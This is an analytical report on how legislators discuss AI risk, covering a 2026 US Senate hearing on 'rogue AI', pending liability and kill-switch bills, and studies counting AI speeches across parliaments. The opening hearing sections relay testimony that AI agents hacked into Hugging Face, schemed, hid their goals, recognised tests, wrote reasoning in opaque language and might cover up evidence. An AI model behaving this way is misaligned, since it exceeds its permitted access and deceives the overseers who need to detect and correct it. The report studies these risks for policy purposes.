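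The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the full title of a subcommittee hearing as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Ten years earlier the Senate had called its first hearing on AI "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The new title is good evidence of Senator Hawley's view but weaker evidence of the Senate's, because he chaired the subcommittee, which otherwise deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

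Painter told the senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued. Marius Hobbhahn, who ran Apollo Research, testified that models were already scheming, a term Hawley and Blumenthal had defined in their bill. He called the recent incidents "warning shots". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had seen one OpenAI model do this the year before, when its written reasoning was not entirely in English. Hobbhahn wanted the law to make companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Such evaluation would suit an organisation like Apollo, but outsiders can hardly do it without that access.

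Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, gave the fullest explanation of the danger. In his opening statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he started from the companies' plan to automate AI research and guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, he wrote, relying on explanations written by AI while everything kept speeding up.

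Kokotajlo said that today's systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, and sometimes hide it. The agents in the July incident had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on tests of it. He gave three reasons why such problems would become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests reveals less. Their written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what they will do. And they are getting so good at hacking that they might be able to cover up the evidence.

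This is worse than the slowness of operators that worried Norbert Wiener, because more time would not help people looking at evidence the machine had altered. Kokotajlo told the senators that his date for automated research was a personal guess, and he led a small organisation whose business was making such forecasts. But the second half of the argument relied on behaviour that Painter's investigators had found, not on the date.

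Kokotajlo asked Congress to make the companies more open and to push them to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps a tenth instead of around half. METR had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and investigated only one of several incidents. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also worried that companies might never report many of their incidents and that lawmakers would not know how common they were.

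Some of the evidence was about people using AI to do harm rather than AI escaping control. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described a failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which AI had helped the attacker. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, was concerned about fraud and harm to children, which are also mostly the work of people. A hearing on "AI agent attacks" could include all of these, but a law requiring an off switch would do little about a criminal whose software was working as intended.

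### Who should pay

Hawley was not sure that AI would lead to human extinction and spent more time on who should pay for the damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. The AI Agent Accountability Act, his bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and both would face criminal penalties for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced the bill, but two other accounts of the hearing describe it as planned.

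Hawley compared an agent to any other product. He argued that its makers should be responsible if they were reckless and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, which is practical because American courts have long experience with dangerous products and a senator can support the idea without believing anything about superintelligence. Lord Reid proposed something similar in 2018, when he wanted every AI system to have a responsible human "parent".

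Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law could address part of the problem. People could sue for negligence or over a defective product, and regulators could act against unfair business practices. One group had sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, and the company called the case "completely without merit". Criminal law was a worse fit, because hacking offences generally require proof that somebody intended the act. OpenAI did not set out to break into Hugging Face, and no court can try an agent. Ohm therefore recommended strict liability, which makes a developer pay whether or not it was careless, for cases of injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting victims of AI cyber-attacks sue under the federal hacking law.

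The threat of damages should make companies more careful. It works less well if nobody finds out who caused the harm, and Kokotajlo expected future systems to hide what they had done. It also works badly for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

Hawley was also suspicious of what the companies wanted. On 29 September the heads of several companies had met President Trump and signed a voluntary commitment to safety that Trump called "morally binding". Some were asking for an exemption from antitrust law that would let them coordinate. "No to the antitrust exemption," Hawley told the hearing. In 2023 his nightmare had been a few corporations controlling AI, and a coordinated slowdown might give them that control. Kim did not think voluntary commitments were enough either and feared "empty declarations".

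### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump than to Hawley. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa had both hopes and fears about AI and wanted stronger safeguards, but she thought a pause would only help Beijing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, partly agreed, describing policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place" if China did not accept similar limits.

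In 2026, members of Congress used the race with China to argue against restricting private companies. British ministers had made a related argument about Japan in 1983, but to justify public spending. The 2026 argument assumes that China would continue at full speed, and that developing the technology first is an advantage even if nobody can reliably control it.

Gallego disputed the first assumption. He said that China had severely restricted the internet and social media, and he doubted that it would "all of a sudden" let rogue agents run wild in such a controlled society. This is a reasonable point about how China would use AI agents, but a weaker one about how fast its laboratories would develop them, because a government can censor what its citizens read while funding ambitious research. Kokotajlo thought that slowing the American companies would also slow China's most advanced work.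 That is much more likely if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on learning from American ones.

Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi had questioned the second assumption in 2025, when they treated superintelligence as a danger whichever country built it. Sanders and Casar dealt with the problem by including an international ban in their bill. Ernst and Peters would presumably reply that the American ban would take effect at once, while the international ban would take effect only if China agreed. The Kill Switch Act is easier to defend against this objection because it would not slow anyone down until something had gone wrong.

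### The state of the bills

The table gives the last step that reports up to 2 October 2026 recorded for each of the four main bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main penalties | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Fines of at least $1 million a day | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
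| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Unveiled on 23 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Announced on 29 September |

Three of the four bills, all except the ban, had sponsors from both main parties. At the hearing Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support S. 2938, a year after he and Hawley had introduced it. Cappelletti reported that the ban was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said in September that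 the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November elections might be remote.

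## Counts of AI speech across parliaments

A historian who looks for warnings about AI may overestimate how often legislators discuss it. Lord Hunt's debate on a moratorium in January 2026 lasted about an hour, and most of what Parliament heard that month had nothing to do with AI. Several researchers have counted ordinary speeches and messages in bulk, usually with software. They counted mentions of AI, or speeches about AI and work, rather than warnings about loss of control, so their results can test only part of what the debates in London and Washington suggest.

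### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches that members and ministers of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Chueri and Törnberg could use only official records that they could divide into separate speeches and match to speakers, so the countries are not a random sample.

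The count also covers only full sittings of lower houses, or of the single chamber where a country has only one. It therefore leaves out the House of Lords, the US Senate and every committee hearing, where members and witnesses in Britain and the US said the most about losing control of AI.

The researchers first searched for words connected with AI and automation in each language. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. This produced 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review each speech in its original language, and it identified 5,317 that concerned AI and work. Of these, 3,076 dealt directly with matters such as jobs, wages or skills, and the others had a looser connection, for example through productivity.

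The model also recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. Chueri and Törnberg did not give it the speaker's party or their own expectations about the results.

| Response | Share of responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workplace safeguards, moratoriums, robot taxes |
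| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lessons in how to use AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

A speech that proposed both training and regulation counts once under each. The figure for compensation is surprisingly small, since earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect arguments about who should make up workers' losses. In 1956 Lord Crook wanted employers to compensate the workers they dismissed. Most members now want more of the technology, as British ministers did in the 1980s.

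Even speeches classed as "regulation" are seldom about keeping control of machines. Chueri and Törnberg grouped these speeches by topic. The largest group, at 36.1 per cent, was about copyright, the media and creative workers. The smallest, at 13.0 per cent, was about software that manages staff and human oversight of that software. The researchers treat the topic figures as exploratory, so these are less reliable than the four main shares.

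### How far to trust the coding

A language model can misread a speech, so people checked a sample. The lead coder read 538 speeches and agreed with the model on whether they concerned AI and work in 97.8 per cent of cases. Two readers can often agree by chance if most speeches belong to one category. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.947, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

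A second person read 190 speeches that the researchers chose for their difficulty. Agreement fell to 85.8 per cent and kappa to 0.679. The model was also somewhat less accurate at identifying responses than at deciding whether a speech was relevant.

Correcting errors of this size could not turn 2.3 per cent into a large share, though the errors might matter in a comparison between two small parties. The checks tested the model's output but not the word search that selected speeches for it. That search missed any speech in which a member described an intelligent machine only in words the researchers had not listed.

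### Parties and governments

Parties differ more in what they say about AI and work than in how often they discuss it. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten by the radical left presented AI as a threat, and fewer than one in three as an opportunity. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches and threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned both about equally but proposed enabling AI more often than restricting it. Greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity and proposed enabling AI as often as restricting it.

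The radical right's enthusiasm for AI seems odd at first, because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely than others to vote for radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg attribute the enthusiasm to how easily AI fits into these parties' existing talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind.

Members of governing parties were more likely than the opposition to call AI an opportunity and to want investment, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. This does not prove that taking office changes anyone's mind, but it matches the behaviour of British ministers in January 2026, when Baroness Lloyd answered a debate about halting superintelligence partly by describing new data centres.

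Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what speakers said about threats. The researchers had already removed every speech that was not about work, so this figure does not show that legislators fear unemployment more than extinction. That second step would have excluded a member who warned only that AI might escape its operators. The study's "workplace control" topic covers employers' power over staff, not human control of AI.

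The study can put an upper limit on how common such warnings were. Speeches that matched the search for AI terms rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the proportion of these speeches that were about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying these figures shows that AI speeches on all other subjects grew only from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent of the total, so work accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in AI speeches. Speeches about loss of control were only part of the remainder, which also included health care, defence, fake videos and every other subject.

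The data stop in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Warnings may have become much more common since.

### A rising count and an unchanged share

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks mentions of AI in legislatures in its AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. The *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) shows that mentions in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 2017–2018 Congress and the next one. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 1,557 mentions in legislatures around the world in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, the latter more than nine times the 2016 total.

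Stanford's researchers got the worldwide figures by searching the published proceedings of 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They counted each session once, however often the phrase came up, so an hour's debate on banning superintelligence adds as much to the total as a passing remark in a debate about fisheries.

A count of the days on which AI is mentioned can rise without any change in how much attention AI receives. Suppose members mention AI on 20 of a parliament's 100 sitting days in an election year, and on 30 of 150 the next year. The count has risen by half, but AI still comes up on one day in five. Conversely, once AI comes up on every sitting day, an increase from one remark a day to fifty doesn't raise the count.

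Counts are also hard to compare between countries. Spain had the highest in 2024, with 314 sessions. China's legislature does not publish full proceedings, so its count came from a single annual government report and could never exceed one a year.

Chueri and Törnberg avoid the problem by dividing the number of AI speeches by the number of all speeches. That share rose by about 60 per cent from 2023 to 2026, so attention to AI did grow in the parliaments they studied, although from a very low level.

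Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the latest AI Index, counts witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress but has no section on mentions of AI in legislatures. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 fits Josh Hawley's explanation of why the Senate's oversight hearings began that year.

Industry's share of these witnesses rose from 13 per cent in 2017 and 2018 to 37 per cent in 2025, close to the share of purely industry witnesses in the six Senate hearings that Leach studied. The share of academics fell from 26 to 15 per cent, and that of government witnesses from 35 to 10 per cent. A mixed category that includes non-profit organisations was slightly larger than industry, at 38 per cent, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group. Independent evaluators such as METR would presumably belong in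 the mixed category.

The same chapter sorts the witnesses into twelve subjects. General AI governance had the most, with 113 over the whole period, followed by national security and defence with 74. Loss of control is not one of the twelve, so a witness such as Stuart Russell probably counts under general governance.

### Does the public move Congress?

Counts show when attention grew but not what caused it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether members of Congress take up AI because the public is talking about it. The study used tweets rather than speeches, with about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, along with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff then used lists of keywords to identify the tweets and articles that discussed innovation, ethics or competition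 with other countries.

Two totals that are both growing will look connected even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used a statistical model that allows for trends and for similarity between consecutive weeks. A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets, roughly a typical fluctuation, was associated with about one and a half extra tweets a week from Congress, or 22 per cent more than usual. A one-standard-deviation rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more from the public. The results of a second model, which tested whether one week's tweets predicted those of the following two weeks, also suggested that the public was leading.

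The results varied by subject. Public tweets about innovation predicted about 20 per cent more tweets from Congress on that subject. The figure for ethics was 13 per cent, but there were so few tweets that chance could easily explain it, and for competition there was almost no effect. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics, but with so little data it is safer to say that the study did not detect one.

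Ethics featured in almost none of members' AI tweets at the start of 2017 but in about half by the end of 2019. Competition rose from almost none to about a quarter over the same period. Something other than public tweeting must explain most of this growth.

There are good reasons not to apply the result to 2026. People who used #AI in 2018 were probably enthusiasts rather than typical voters. A news story could also have prompted the public and Congress to tweet in the same week, and the models do not account for focusing events like the Hugging Face breach. Schiff's ethics category combines safety with bias, inequality and human rights, so it would not show a change in talk about loss of control.

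### Choices in a study of Westminster

Ajda Pretnar Žagar's project at the University of Helsinki shows how much a result can depend on decisions made during the research. It covered British debates from 2015 to July 2022, in which 1,025 speeches mentioned AI. More than 250 of those speeches were from 2018, the year of the Lords committee's report.

A first picture of the most frequent words was useless because it was full of phrases such as "noble Lady", so Pretnar Žagar removed these by hand. Software then arranged the sentences about AI by similarity of meaning. They did not fall into clear groups, so Pretnar Žagar set the number of groups at four. These were about health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. None was about risk, although setting the number at five might have produced a group that was.

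For the period from December 2022 to April 2024, Pretnar Žagar collected 501 more speeches, and this time a topic on the risks of AI appeared. The blog post calls this an encouraging shift and connects it with the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. But the first set includes any speech that mentioned AI, while the second includes only speeches from debates with AI in the title. Members are more likely to discuss the risks of AI in a debate about AI than in one about hospitals, so some of the shift may come from the change of method. Members did discuss extinction in 2023, but it is uncertain how much more common such talk had become.

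One of the simplest techniques, listing the words that were unusually frequent in each year, was also the most informative. The lists pointed to automation in 2017, health care in 2018 and 2019, defence in 2021 and the summit in 2023. A diagram of which words appeared near each other failed because nearly all of them were connected. It showed that "data" and "use" often occurred together, but not whether members wanted people to use data more, less or with greater care. A search for "control" near "AI" would have the same problem.

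### What a count of loss of control would need

None of these studies has a separate category for loss of control. Chueri and Törnberg's method could include one, since they have already gathered the speeches about AI. The main difficulty is that even a small error rate greatly distorts the count when a subject is rare.

Suppose that 50 of the 19,411 speeches warned about loss of control, and that a model found all 50 but also wrongly picked out 1 per cent of the others. Of the 244 speeches it picked out, 194, or about four in five, would be mistakes. A person could remove these by reading all 244 speeches in a few days. Researchers would also need to add upper houses and committees, and to check whether several members had drawn on the same briefing.

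### Australia and Canada

Australia had the third-highest count in the AI Index for 2024, with 123 sessions, behind Spain and Ireland. The count doesn't show what Australian members thought about AI. Chueri and Törnberg find that governing parties prefer enablement on average, but one of their examples is a 2026 speech by a member of Australia's governing Labor Party, who linked AI to risks to the livelihoods of workers or artists and wanted tighter limits.

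Chueri and Törnberg list Canada among the countries whose legislators lean most strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity for work. In 2025 a Liberal linked public investment in AI to well-paid jobs in the future. That year a New Democrat talked about AI replacing workers and proposed employment insurance and income support, in one of the rare speeches that called for compensation. The government's 2024 budget had included C$2.4 billion to "secure Canada's AI advantage", though part of the money was for a new AI Safety Institute.

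Yet by early June 2026 nine MPs and four senators had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. One of the nine, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, so more than nine MPs supported it. The statement defines superintelligent systems partly by their ability to "escape human oversight", much as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill did.

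A campaign group wrote the call, which is not part of the parliamentary record. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, many more than had publicly supported its case.

Canadian committees had been hearing similar concerns from witnesses. On 26 February 2026, Geoffrey Hinton appeared before a Senate committee studying the effects of AI, and its chair introduced him as the "Godfather of AI" (Senate of Canada, 2026). Connor Leahy of ControlAI and a professor of cybersecurity law appeared before another Senate committee on 15 April. In the Commons, the industry committee was studying the "opportunities, risks and regulation" of AI in important industries (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

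The Senate chamber was also holding an inquiry into the safe and productive use of AI. The Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a 9 June speech in which a senator mentioned AI that summarised medical appointments, helped students with research and was "reportedly firing missiles in Iran". A count of lower-house speeches would miss both the senators' worries about weapons and the witnesses they invited.

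The Canadian signatories also do not follow the party pattern that Chueri and Törnberg found for work. They include Liberals, Conservatives, Bloc members and an independent, but no New Democrats or Greens, who had few seats. Support for restrictions crossed party lines in Britain and the United States too. Legislators' fear of superintelligence may therefore depend much less on party than their fear for jobs does. But campaigners try to recruit supporters from every party, so the signatures probably make the fear look more evenly spread than it is.
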